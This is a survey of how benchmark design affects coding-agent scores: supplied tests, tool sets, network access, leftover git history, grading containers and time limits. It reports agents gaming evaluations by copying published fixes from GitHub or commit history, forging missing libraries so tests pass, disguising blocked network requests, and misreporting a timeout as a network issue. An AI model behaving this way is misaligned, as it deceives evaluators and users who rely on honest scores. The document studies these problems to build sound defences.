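Supplying better tests helped the repair agent instead of harming it. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B to write tests, which raised its success rate at that task to 62.2%. With the trained model's tests, the original repair agent solved 64.1% of the tasks, 2.9 points more than with no supplied test.

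A supplied test helps when it contains information the repair agent had missed. In one task, Sphinx, a documentation generator, mangled the description of a parameter of type `dict(str, str)` because it split the text at the space after the comma. The repair agent's first patch changed an unrelated parser. The supplied test then printed the expected text next to the broken text, `str) name (dict(str,)`, and the agent found and fixed the right parser.

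GPT-5.6 gained from tests it had written itself, so even a fresh reading of the issue by the same model has some value. The true tests add more because they reflect the original developers' decisions, including some that the issue doesn't mention.

This may be why the two kinds of test differed so much on SWE-Bench Pro. Tao and colleagues note that the median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests and the median Verified task has one, while each generated test targets only one behavior. Another likely cause is the unstated requirements that Dan and colleagues found in many of the original Pro tasks, because an agent that has only the issue and the old code can't be expected to write tests for them.

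Some of the gains with a supplied test may come from the extra computation used to write the test and carry out up to five rounds of revision, since Tao and colleagues didn't give the baseline an equal amount. But extra revision alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, since performance dropped with Qwen's own tests.

These results fit with those of Lin and colleagues. Taking away an agent's own tests lowered scores only slightly on Python bug fixes because those tests mostly reflected the agent's existing assumptions. Showing the agent results from the grading tests, as Aider's benchmark does after a failed first attempt, can raise scores by many points.

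### Testing after the last edit

An analysis by Dan and colleagues seems to contradict this. It covered 5,778 runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2, in which three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) each attempted all 642 tasks in three agent harnesses. Runs in which the agent tested its code after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This held for all three models, with agent harness, programming language and run length held constant. A program sorted the agents' commands into testing, editing and other activities, and its labels matched a human reader's on 147 of 150 sampled commands.

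Doubling the odds of solving a task raises a 90% pass rate to only 94.7%. The odds are the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones, so a 90% pass rate means odds of 9 to 1, and doubling them gives 18 to 1.

The comparison also doesn't show that testing caused the success. Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent that struggles with a hard task may be less likely to finish with an orderly test. Suppose testing had no effect at all in the following made-up case:

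| Tasks | Solved, with or without a final test | Runs with a final test | Runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy tasks | 98% | 450 | 50 |
| 500 hard tasks | 80% | 300 | 200 |

The agent would succeed in 681 of the 750 runs with a final test (90.8%, or odds of 9.9 to 1) and 209 of the 250 without one (83.6%, or 5.1 to 1). Testing would appear to roughly double the odds of success, even though it had no effect on the results. Keeping language and run length constant only partly solves this problem, because two Go tasks that take equally long can still differ in difficulty.

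The order of events creates a second link. When a test fails, the agent usually edits the code again, so that test no longer comes after the last edit. Runs that end with a test are therefore mostly runs in which the agent's own test passed. A passing test is some evidence of a good patch, even if the patch would have been just as good without the test.

Lin and colleagues avoided both problems by giving the same tasks to the same agents with and without execution. Their experiment is better evidence about cause, but only for Python bug fixes. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has longer tasks, many of them in Go and TypeScript, where running a build reveals type errors that an agent might miss when reading the code. Part of the association in that benchmark could well be a real benefit of testing.

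### Removing other tools but keeping the shell

In the remaining experiments, agents could always run code, but the researchers removed the specialized tools for reading, searching and editing files. A capable model can replace these tools with shell commands. In 2024, SWE-agent's developers had found that agents scored 10.7 points higher with such tools than with a plain shell. mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, later scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, so it was no longer clear that models needed the specialized tools.

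*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three tool sets in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in Codex with GPT-5.5. The first was the agent's default set. The second removed the file-editing tools but kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching files. The third had only `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell code in a session that stays open between calls. Each agent attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 new computation tasks, such as data processing, three times with each tool set.

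The table shows how the single-tool version differed from the cheaper of the other two, which was the shell version on the computation tasks and the default set on SWE-bench.

| Tasks | Agent harness | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

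None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant. Of the changes in cost, only the two large savings were.

Codex saved money on SWE-bench by combining several lookups in one script and printing only what it needed. Its longest outputs shrank from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. Claude Code had to write a Python script for each edit instead of using its editing tool, and produced 40% more output tokens. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it usually failed with at least one of the three tool sets. On tasks it usually solved with all three, the single tool cost only 4.1% more.

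Yang and colleagues could switch off tools in Claude Code, but Codex had no setting to disable its editing tool, so they used the prompt to tell Codex not to edit with that tool. Codex mostly complied. In one set of logs, they counted 344 uses of the editing tool with the default tools, seven with the shell version and four with the single tool. They conclude that the choice of tools affects an agent's cost but not its answers, at least for models of this strength.

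Weaker models, and at least one fairly strong one, don't follow that pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own agent harness and compared a full tool set with the bash shell alone. The full set had bash plus separate tools to read, write, edit, list and search files and to fetch web pages. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one run per task. The table gives pass rates in percent.

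| Model | Verified, full set | Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, full set | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model failed mostly because it kept calling tools that had been removed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Its low score therefore reflects the tool calls it learned in training as much as its ability to solve the tasks. The score might have been different if the harness had reported the error and let the model try again.

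The largest Nemotron did slightly better with bash alone, at about half the cost on Verified. It wrote more code at a time, with a median largest edit of 54 lines instead of 18.

Mistral lost 23.2 points on Verified but gained 6.7 on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how it used its tools. When it had every tool, it used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on Verified, where it relied more on the tools for reading, searching and editing files. Without those tools, it ended 32.8% of its Verified runs without changing a file, compared with 1.2% when it had them.

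They also removed the tool that models use to keep a written plan, along with its instructions. The smallest model's pass rate on Verified dropped from 25.2% to 13.6%, and its median run shortened from 40 turns to five. The other three models scored between 0.4 and 2.6 points higher without the planning tool. Another tool let models retrieve old command output that the harness had removed from their context. The models hardly ever used it, and having it made no consistent difference to the pass rate.

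The bash-only comparison changes more than the list of tools. The full set also comes with different instructions, a check that the agent has read a file before editing it, and automatic error messages after edits to Python files. Fan and colleagues can't say which of these matters most. The differences on Terminal-Bench are also uncertain, since one task is worth 1.1 points and only the smallest model's loss was statistically significant.

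The results on Verified are firmer and show that a rule about tools can reverse a ranking. Mistral beats the largest Nemotron by 2.8 points with the full set of tools but trails it by 24 with bash alone. A leaderboard that gives every model only a shell treats them all alike, but it could greatly understate how well a model like Mistral performs for users who give it editing tools.

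## Network access and where the patch is graded

An agent with only a shell can download a published fix if its container has an internet connection. Every benchmark drawn from public repositories has this weakness, because a task enters the benchmark only after the project's maintainers have accepted a fix. That fix remains on GitHub, in copies of the repository and in later releases. When evaluators blocked web access and removed leftover version history, one system's score on SWE-Bench Pro dropped by 20.7 points and another's by less than one point.

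### Fixes left in the version history

The fix can also be in the container from the start. Git, which tracks changes to a project's files, keeps the repository's history in a hidden folder. To prepare a task, the benchmark's developers copy the repository and reset the visible files to the base commit. Unless someone removes the later commits from the hidden folder, ordinary Git commands can display them.

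SWE-bench had this fault first, then SWE-Bench Pro. The fault can also survive a partial repair. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and found that the container-building code cleaned the Git history only for Python projects. For the others, it removed the link to GitHub but left the local history intact. Some task descriptions contained pull request numbers that led agents to the right commit. After a full clean-up, none of the eight models tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower.

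*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such run. The task came from bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages, and its description hinted that the bug was a regression. Before editing anything, the agent searched the commit history for the original fix. It found a commit with the same change as the official solution and followed it almost line for line.

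Evaluators clean the repository history in different ways. Epoch AI, which runs SWE-bench Verified without network access, deletes everything after the date of the original issue. The default harness in the vulnerability study deletes the whole history and starts a new one with a single commit. Deleting everything is safer because an older commit may contain the answer to a regression, but it also removes records a maintainer would have, such as the reason for an odd line of code.

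A third approach leaves the history in place and forbids agents to read it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans two git commands, and where the agent harness can't block them, the evaluators mark any successful run that used them as failed. The rule penalizes agents that used the commands only to read old commits, and other git commands can still reveal the fix.

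### How much retrieval raises scores

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect of the history alone. With the internet off, 13 commercial models attempted SWE-Bench Pro in the public containers and in cleaned copies with identical working files. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in the cleaned containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3. The other ten models' scores changed by about one point or less, which is within ordinary variation between runs.

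The researchers also counted tasks that a model solved after displaying the exact commit with the reference solution. These were 4% to 5.5% of all tasks for the three affected models. The count is a lower bound, because an agent can also find the same code in a merge, a later commit or a release.

An agent can benefit from leftover history without intending to cheat. In a second experiment, the researchers told four open-weight Qwen models to study the history of each file before editing it, which is normal debugging advice. Qwen3.6 27B then solved 66.8% of tasks in the public containers, compared with 51.4% without the advice and 49.7% in cleaned containers. A harness with this kind of prompt would look much better than other harnesses on a benchmark with leftover history.

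Web access gives a model more ways to find a fix. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, nearly half of the original 731. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks, or about two-thirds. The other 114 are a rough measure of how many solves copying added.

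SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Dan and colleagues report that when this version blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Identical runs also disagree on some tasks, but chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction.

Liu and Han (2026) had to discard early results from *What Does a Harness Buy?*, their comparison of agent harnesses, for this reason. They searched the agents' tool calls for fixes retrieved from GitHub and found them in 312 of 439 DeepSeek and Qwen trials (71%). In 152 of these, the agent had cited the task's own issue or pull request number. Claude models retrieved the fix in 4 of 445 trials.

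Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The agents chose when to search, so the two groups' tasks may have differed in difficulty, and the 25-point gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much retrieval helped. Liu and Han first put the offline condition in the prompt, then enforced it at the network level after the audit.

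Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, measured the combined effect of the web and the git history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an agent read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the accepted change or the fixed file on the web and reproduced it, and in 9% it took the fix from the git history. Cursor then reran several models in a stricter harness that replaced the history with a single commit and blocked network access except to package registries, the servers from which programmers install libraries.

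The table compares scores with the leaks open and closed. In the first three rows, only the git history was closed. In the others, most of the web was closed as well.

| Source and benchmark | Model | Open (%) | Closed (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | −6.9 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | −3.3 |
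| | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8 | 43.4 | −14.4 |
| Jain, SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 |
| | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 |
| Jain, SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | −9.1 |
| | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | −7.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | −0.3 |

Closing the leaks reversed the ranking of two models on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the ordinary harness but trailed it by 4.5 in the strict one. Cursor had a commercial interest in the comparison, but the result was unfavorable to its own model.

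Retrieval is far more common than the drops in pass rate suggest. Jain's auditing agent judged that Opus 4.8 retrieved the solution in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, which is about 55% of all tasks. Opus's pass rate fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve solutions, so it could probably solve about three-quarters of the tasks it had retrieved solutions for by itself.

The size of the effect can vary for the same model. Cleaning the history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 6.9 points in one study, but by less than one point in Cursor's, which also blocked web access. The studies used different agent harnesses and prompts, and Jain reports that attempts to find the fix became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents had web access on SWE-bench tasks, but fewer than 1% of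 tool calls used it, and a manual check found no case of an agent looking up the fix.

Subtracting a standard amount cannot correct an open-network score, because the rates range from zero to 71%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories.

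### The locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues designed what they call a locked protocol to stop retrieval during the run and reject changes made outside the patch. It works as follows:

1. The evaluation harness starts a container whose git history no longer includes the fix. The network is open at this stage, while the harness sets up the agent.
2. Before the agent begins work, the harness closes the network to every address except the model endpoint, the server that runs the model.
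3. The evaluators disable the web tools of the agent harness. Some of these run on outside servers, so the container's network rules wouldn't stop them.
4. When the agent finishes or its time runs out, the harness saves its changes to the repository as a patch.
5. The harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container and runs the grading tests there. It opens the network again for this step, because 32 tasks download dependencies during testing.
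6. If this grade disagrees with a grade from the agent's own container, the harness grades the patch in two more fresh containers. The majority of the three fresh grades counts.

The network rule mattered even for a model that rarely looked for fixes. With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the repository the task came from. The protocol prevented all such downloads.

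Evaluators can set such rules in Harbor's configuration file. Harbor's *Network Policy* defines three modes: an open network, no network, and an allowlist of permitted addresses. A benchmark's developers can choose a different mode for setup, the agent's work and grading. Without separate phases, a rule strict enough for the agent would also stop the harness from installing the agent. If the service that runs the containers can't enforce the requested mode, Harbor does not start the trial, which prevents it from running under a weaker rule.

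### What a fresh container changes

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the grading tests in the container that the agent had just used. It first restored the test files but not the rest of the container, so the grade could depend on changes that never appeared in the patch, including altered libraries or programs that the tests rely on. Dan and colleagues confirmed with a scripted agent that a run could pass without editing the project's source code.

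Some models also benefited from this during real tasks. When the closed network kept them from downloading a library, Gemini, Opus 5 and Inkling sometimes made a fake version of it. These runs passed in the agent's container but failed in the fresh one, where the fake library was missing. Closing the network prevented one way of cheating but encouraged another, which is a good reason to combine a closed network with grading in a fresh container.

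Grading in the container where the agent worked can also mark correct work as failed. Dan and colleagues graded this way when they compared three agent harnesses, but not for their main results. Node is the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and two of the harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, came with a different version of it than the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the harness's version, which made the grader crash, and all 13 counted as failures.

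Grading in a fresh container can't catch forgeries included in the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library added to the repository. Dan and colleagues look for these separately by checking patches for suspicious dependency entries and large new folders that resemble outside software. They also search the logs for downloads and changes to stored packages.

A repository task is easy to grade in a separate container because the grader needs only the agent's patch. Tasks that ask for a working machine are harder to grade this way. Harbor introduced separate grading containers in May 2026, and the grader receives only the files that a task lists for copying (Harbor, 2026). A server that the agent left running isn't copied, so the task has to make the agent save something that the grader can test. However, separate containers let a task's developers install the grader's dependencies in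 advance, which avoids failures caused by unreliable downloads.

### Blocking some sites or allowing only one

SWE-Bench Pro Verified keeps the network open but blocks a list of sites that host code. This is easy to add to an existing benchmark, and agents can still read documentation and install packages. Its weakness is that someone has to anticipate every site with a copy of the answer. In Cursor's audit, for example, one agent found a page that mirrored SWE-bench and displayed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

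An allowlist blocks every site not on it, so it excludes new mirrors without a new rule. Cursor's strict harness allows package registries, which keeps installation working, but registries also distribute later releases of the same projects, often with the fix included. Jain therefore describes the control as best-effort.

Allowing only the model endpoint closes that route as well. In one run under the locked protocol, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model endpoint, but the request was still blocked. The agent can still reach the web through the allowed endpoint if the company that runs the model offers web search there, so Dan and colleagues had to disable those search tools too.

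### What a closed network costs

Software often needs network access, and evaluators have to find these dependencies one by one. Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks drawn from `requests`, a Python library for web communication, because the grading tests call a public web service and hang without it. They also had to preinstall a program that OpenCode's search tools download at first use. Otherwise OpenCode would have lost those tools, and its score would have partly reflected a failed download.

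An agent without web access can also lose information about the task, because it can't open the links or images that some issues include. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* accepts this loss on the grounds that leaked answers are the greater risk.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, at least, the closed network didn't make any task impossible, since at least one system in the main comparison solved each of the 642 tasks offline. Cursor's results also suggest that legitimate web use contributes little on this kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 lost no more than a point when most of the web became unavailable, and it should have lost more if documentation and search were important.

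A closed benchmark is still less like real work, where programmers look up documentation, read discussions of similar bugs and install new libraries. It doesn't measure how well an agent does these things. Jain argues that broad access may be a legitimate part of a task when the aim is to test how an agent uses its surroundings. A pass rate from a closed container is better evidence of how well a system can repair code using the repository and its own knowledge.

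### Terminal-Bench's open internet

Terminal-Bench 2 leaves the network open because its tasks require it. To catch solutions found online, Terminal-Bench requires a full log for every passing trial on its leaderboard. An AI agent reads these logs, and a trial gets a score of 0 if the tested agent found the solution online. Submitters can challenge the decision.

This keeps tasks that need a download, but the judge has to distinguish an agent that read a tool's manual from one that read an answer to the task, and a page of example code can serve as both. The judge can also miss an agent retrieving an answer that a network rule would have blocked.

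Scoring retrieved solutions as 0 also measures something different from blocking the network and rerunning the task. If Cursor had given a 0 to every success its auditor judged to be retrieved, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro. In the strict harness it scored 73%. The 32% counts how often the model solved a task without looking up the answer when it had the choice, while the 73% is closer to what it can do without the answer. For a benchmark where many agents search for solutions, scores from these two policies shouldn't appear in the same column.

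### Fixes the model remembers

No network rule can block a fix that the model learned in training, because the model endpoint has to stay open and a remembered fix arrives through it as part of an ordinary reply. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their protocol, since the public repositories and their fixes are older than the models they tested.

OpenAI tested for such memories in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details. For one Django task, Gemini needed only the task's identifier to reproduce the developers' exact pattern for checking usernames. Claude recalled a fix in another project, along with a programmer's comment from the deleted lines.

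Memory can also help a model pass a test with unstated requirements. In another Django task, the hidden tests used a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had probably added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it. Network logs alone would not have revealed this.

OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. Tasks from private repositories reduce both problems because their fixes aren't on the public web and normally aren't in the training data. Cursor prefers these tasks for its own benchmark, partly because agents can then use the web as they would at work.

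## Time limits on single commands and on the grading tests

Many agent harnesses limit how long they wait for a single command, so an agent with permission to run the project's tests may still not see their results. By default, mini-SWE-agent kills a command after 30 seconds, while Claude Code waits two minutes and then lets the command continue in the background. The grading tests have a separate time limit. If they exceed it, the task usually counts as failed, even if the patch was correct.

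### What happens to a slow command

The simplest rule is to kill the process when a command exceeds its time limit. mini-SWE-agent does this by running each command with Python's `subprocess.run`, which also raises an error that can include the output up to that point. How much of that output the model sees depends on the harness.

A timeout message alone doesn't show the model whether the command was almost finished, stuck in a loop or waiting for someone to type a password. Partial output can help. A list of passing tests that breaks off suggests a slow test suite, while a question on the last line suggests a program waiting for input. But many programs write their output in large blocks when they aren't connected to a terminal, so a test suite may have run well past the last test in the output.

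Killing a Git command partway through can also leave a lock file in the repository, which can block later Git commands. Git creates this file while it updates its records and normally deletes it afterward. Dan and colleagues changed the SWE-Bench Pro grader to clear such files before it runs the hidden tests.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally keeps a command running in the background after it reaches its timeout. The model receives a message with the time limit, a task ID and the path of a file that collects the output. It can therefore treat the command as unfinished rather than failed, and read the file later. The model can also request a longer timeout in advance, up to ten minutes by default. Commands that start with `sleep` stop at their timeout, as do all commands if an operator turns off background tasks.

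Background commands have their own time limit when Claude Code runs unattended, as it does in a benchmark. If the prompt is plain text on the command line, a command gets ten more minutes by default after moving to the background. Anthropic introduced this limit in version 2.1.285. Dan and colleagues used version 2.1.278, so a long build could end differently in their runs than in version 2.1.285.

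Codex returns control to the model much sooner. *Allow unified_exec to early exit*, a change to its code, gives a default wait of ten seconds, or less if the command finishes first. A longer command keeps running in a background terminal, which the model can check by sending empty input. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lets each check wait up to five minutes.

The table lists the default behavior. The entries for mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi come from Dan and colleagues, who tested versions 2.4.6, 1.18.29 and 0.85.0.

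| Agent harness | Default wait | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 30 seconds | The harness kills the command |
| Claude Code | 2 minutes | The command moves to the background |
| Codex | 10 seconds | The command keeps running and the model can check on it |
| OpenCode, Pi | No limit | The model waits until the command ends |

The name of the agent harness isn't enough to know which limit applied, because evaluators and other software can set their own:

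- Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks backed by the UK government, gives each command 210 seconds in its version of SWE-bench.
- EvalScope, an open-source evaluation framework, copies mini-SWE-agent's command format for a small version of SWE-bench Verified but allows 60 seconds.
- GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*, which covers agents in automated workflows, gives defaults of 60 seconds per tool call for Claude and 120 for Codex.

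### A four-minute test suite under three limits

Suppose a Python project has 480 tests that run at a steady two per second, so the whole suite takes four minutes. An agent edits the code and breaks the 300th test, which would run after two and a half minutes. The agent then runs the full suite with `pytest`, a common Python test runner.

| Rule | First response | Tests finished by then | Does the agent learn about the broken test? |
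|---|---|---|---|
| Kill after 30 seconds | Timeout message after 30 seconds | 60 | Not from this run |
| Kill after 2 minutes | Timeout message after 2 minutes | 240 | Not from this run |
| Move to background after 2 minutes | Task ID and output file after 2 minutes | 240 | Yes, from the file once the suite finishes |
| No limit | Full output after 4 minutes | 480 | Yes |

Under either killing rule, every visible result is a pass. An agent that takes these passes as a sign that the patch is safe will submit broken code. Even if the broken test ran early, the agent would probably see only an F among the dots for passing tests, because `pytest` normally prints failure details at the end.

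The quickest way for an agent to adapt to a 30-second limit is to run only the test files closest to its edit, which may take a few seconds. But if the edit breaks a pass-to-pass test in another file, the agent won't notice, and the patch will score zero.

The agent can also split the suite into batches. It needs at least eight, and more in practice, because startup takes up some of each batch's 30 seconds. Splitting doesn't help if a single test takes longer than 30 seconds.

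The third option is to start the whole suite as a background job and check on it:

1. The agent runs `pytest > /tmp/test.log 2>&1 &`. The last character puts the job in the background, and the rest sends its output to a file. Without that file, the job would keep the harness's output channel open, and the harness would go on waiting until the timeout.
2. The agent runs `sleep 25; tail /tmp/test.log`, which waits 25 seconds and prints the end of the file.
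3. It repeats the second command until the test summary appears.

Four minutes of testing takes about ten checks at 25 seconds each, or fewer if the model is slow to reply. Each check is another call to the model with the whole conversation as input, so checking repeatedly uses extra tokens.

Claude Code needs fewer steps than Codex. The model can set a five-minute limit when it starts the test suite and get the complete result in one reply. If it doesn't set a limit, the suite moves to the background after two minutes and still finishes. Codex returns control to the model after ten seconds, and the model can then wait for the rest of the run with a single check.

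If the agent edits the code while the test suite is running in the background, some tests may load the old version and others the new one, in which case the results won't be accurate for either version.

Without a limit, the agent gets the full result from one command, but a test that hangs can use up the rest of the task's time. The agent can prevent this with GNU `timeout`, a standard program that runs another command and kills it if it is still running after a chosen interval. For this suite, `timeout 300 pytest` would leave a minute to spare.

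These strategies depend on the model recognizing that a command has timed out. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, *Compiling for testing gets aborted, please make that smarter*, a user complained that a coding agent had cut off a slow compilation of a Swift project, killed the compiler processes, blamed a network issue and saved its changes anyway. The user suggested that agents watch the output for signs of progress instead of relying on a fixed timeout. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a time limit can lead an agent to a false conclusion about the code or its environment.

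### Waiting under the 30-second limit

In their runs with mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, Dan and colleagues also measured how the agents spent their time. Testing, building and checking code for errors took up 30% to 58% of GLM-5.3's time, depending on the harness, and 30% to 42% of Kimi K3's. Inkling spent more of its time, 42% to 51%, reading and searching. These shares include the time the models took to respond, so they overstate how long the commands ran.

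For mini-SWE-agent, the researchers also charted the time agents spent waiting for background jobs because of the 30-second limit. The chart confirms that agents work around the limit, but the researchers give no number for the waiting time.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about as many tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which limits each command to 30 seconds, as in Pi and OpenCode, which have no limit. This suggests that strong models can work within the limit on these tasks. However, Pi and OpenCode also have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, which may also have affected the results. A direct test would run the same harness twice and change only the command timeout.

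### When the grading tests run out of time

The grader runs a fixed script, so it can't adapt as an agent can. If the script takes too long, the evaluation harness stops it and grades whatever results the script has produced.

A typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. If the grader runs out of time after 40 of the 52 tests, the other 12 are missing from the log and count as failures. The task then scores zero, even if all 40 tests passed, including the one that checks the bug fix. It would get the same score if the patch had made the other 12 tests fail.

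The original SWE-Bench Pro grader made timeouts more likely by running far more tests than it needed. For Go projects, it ran `go test ./...`, which tests every package in the repository, although only certain tests counted toward the grade. For 253 tasks, Dan and colleagues limited the command to packages with graded tests, which removed timeouts and out-of-memory failures. They also found scripts for 231 tasks that ran the full test suite, and restricted them to the graded tests.

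Running tests in parallel can shorten grading, but it caused a different failure here. A `pytest` plugin that chose the number of parallel workers automatically started up to 128 of them for small test files, then crashed with a message that no tests had run. The researchers limited `pytest` to four workers on 239 tasks and made a similar change for 83 tasks that use Ansible's own test program.

Narrowing the tests doesn't make grading more lenient, because the grader ignored the other tests anyway. But the script can wrongly leave out a test that counts. The team had to correct the selection on three tasks where it had omitted the packages that define the graded tests. Their paper reports how many tasks they repaired but not how many correct patches the old grader had failed because of a timeout.

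*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) compared Codex with SPELL, a programming language in which the model writes the code that controls its own next steps, on the 80 tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.1. Both used GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the grading tests had a limit of 600 seconds per task. The same five tasks exceeded that limit in all six runs. One was `build-initramfs-qemu`, which involves a file system that Linux uses during startup. The other four have SWE-bench in their names and come from the Python libraries astropy (two tasks), fsspec and langcodes.

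O'Connor's total of 80 includes the five tasks that the grader didn't finish, so no system in these runs could have scored above 75, or 93.8%. Codex's best result was 43 tasks, which is 53.8% of all 80 but 57.3% of the 75 that the grader finished. The comparison between Codex and SPELL is still fair, since both lost the same tasks. A comparison with another team's score could be off by up to 6.3 points if that team's grader finished all five.

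O'Connor regraded the patches from Codex's low-effort run with a limit of 3,600 seconds instead of 600, and all five tasks timed out again. O'Connor then ran the tests for the langcodes task with Codex installed but the code unchanged. They finished within 600 seconds and failed in the ordinary way, so O'Connor kept the five tasks in the results.

That check shows that the grader could finish on one of the five tasks and that installing Codex wasn't enough to make it hang, but not that the agents' patches were wrong. Tests on unrepaired code can fail almost immediately, while a correct fix may let them continue to a slow step that never ran before.

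Grading the reference solution under the same limit would be more informative. If it also timed out, the task or the grader would be at fault. If it finished quickly, the more likely cause would be the agents' patches, which might contain an endless loop. SWE-Bench Pro V2 passes this check, but even on such a benchmark, a correct patch could time out if it ran much more slowly than the reference. Evaluators therefore also need to record grading timeouts separately from failed tests.

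## Time limits on the whole task

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The maintainers later noticed that OB-1 had run under different time limits from the other agents. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that most of the benchmark's 80 tasks had a limit of five minutes, while OpenBlock Labs had allowed 30 minutes for every task. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, left two unchanged and shortened three.

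The maintainers compared this to giving one student extra time in an exam. They believed the company had acted in good faith, but they replaced its score with a footnote until it could resubmit. The extra time could easily have decided the ranking, but OB-1 returned to first place when OpenBlock Labs quickly reran the benchmark with the correct limits.

### How a limit separates fast agents from slow ones

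Suppose two agents would each solve the same 80% of tasks if they had unlimited time. On those tasks, the faster agent has a median finishing time of four minutes and the slower one nine minutes. If the finishing times follow an exponential distribution, each agent finishes half of its remaining solvable tasks in every further period as long as its median. With a time limit of t minutes and a median of m minutes,

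pass rate = 80% × (1 − 2^(−t/m)).

| Time limit | Faster agent (%) | Slower agent (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 46.4 | 25.6 | 20.8 |
| 10 minutes | 65.9 | 43.0 | 22.9 |
| 20 minutes | 77.5 | 62.9 | 14.6 |
| 40 minutes | 79.9 | 76.3 | 3.6 |

With a five-minute limit, the faster agent looks almost twice as capable as the slower one, but with a 40-minute limit the two are nearly equal. Both results are correct. The five-minute score mostly measures speed, while the 40-minute score mostly measures which tasks an agent can solve at all.

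The example also shows why the maintainers rejected the original OB-1 score. If the slower agent had 30 minutes per task and the faster one had five, the slower agent would score 72% and lead by 26 points.

### Giving agents up to 32 times as long

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its repaired version, 2.1. Each task had its own time limit, which its contributor had originally set from experience.

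Under the standard limits, more than half of the failed attempts timed out. The share was 68% for Claude Code and 18% for Gemini CLI, Google's agent harness. These two harnesses ran different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the harness alone. The percentages exclude attempts that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent.

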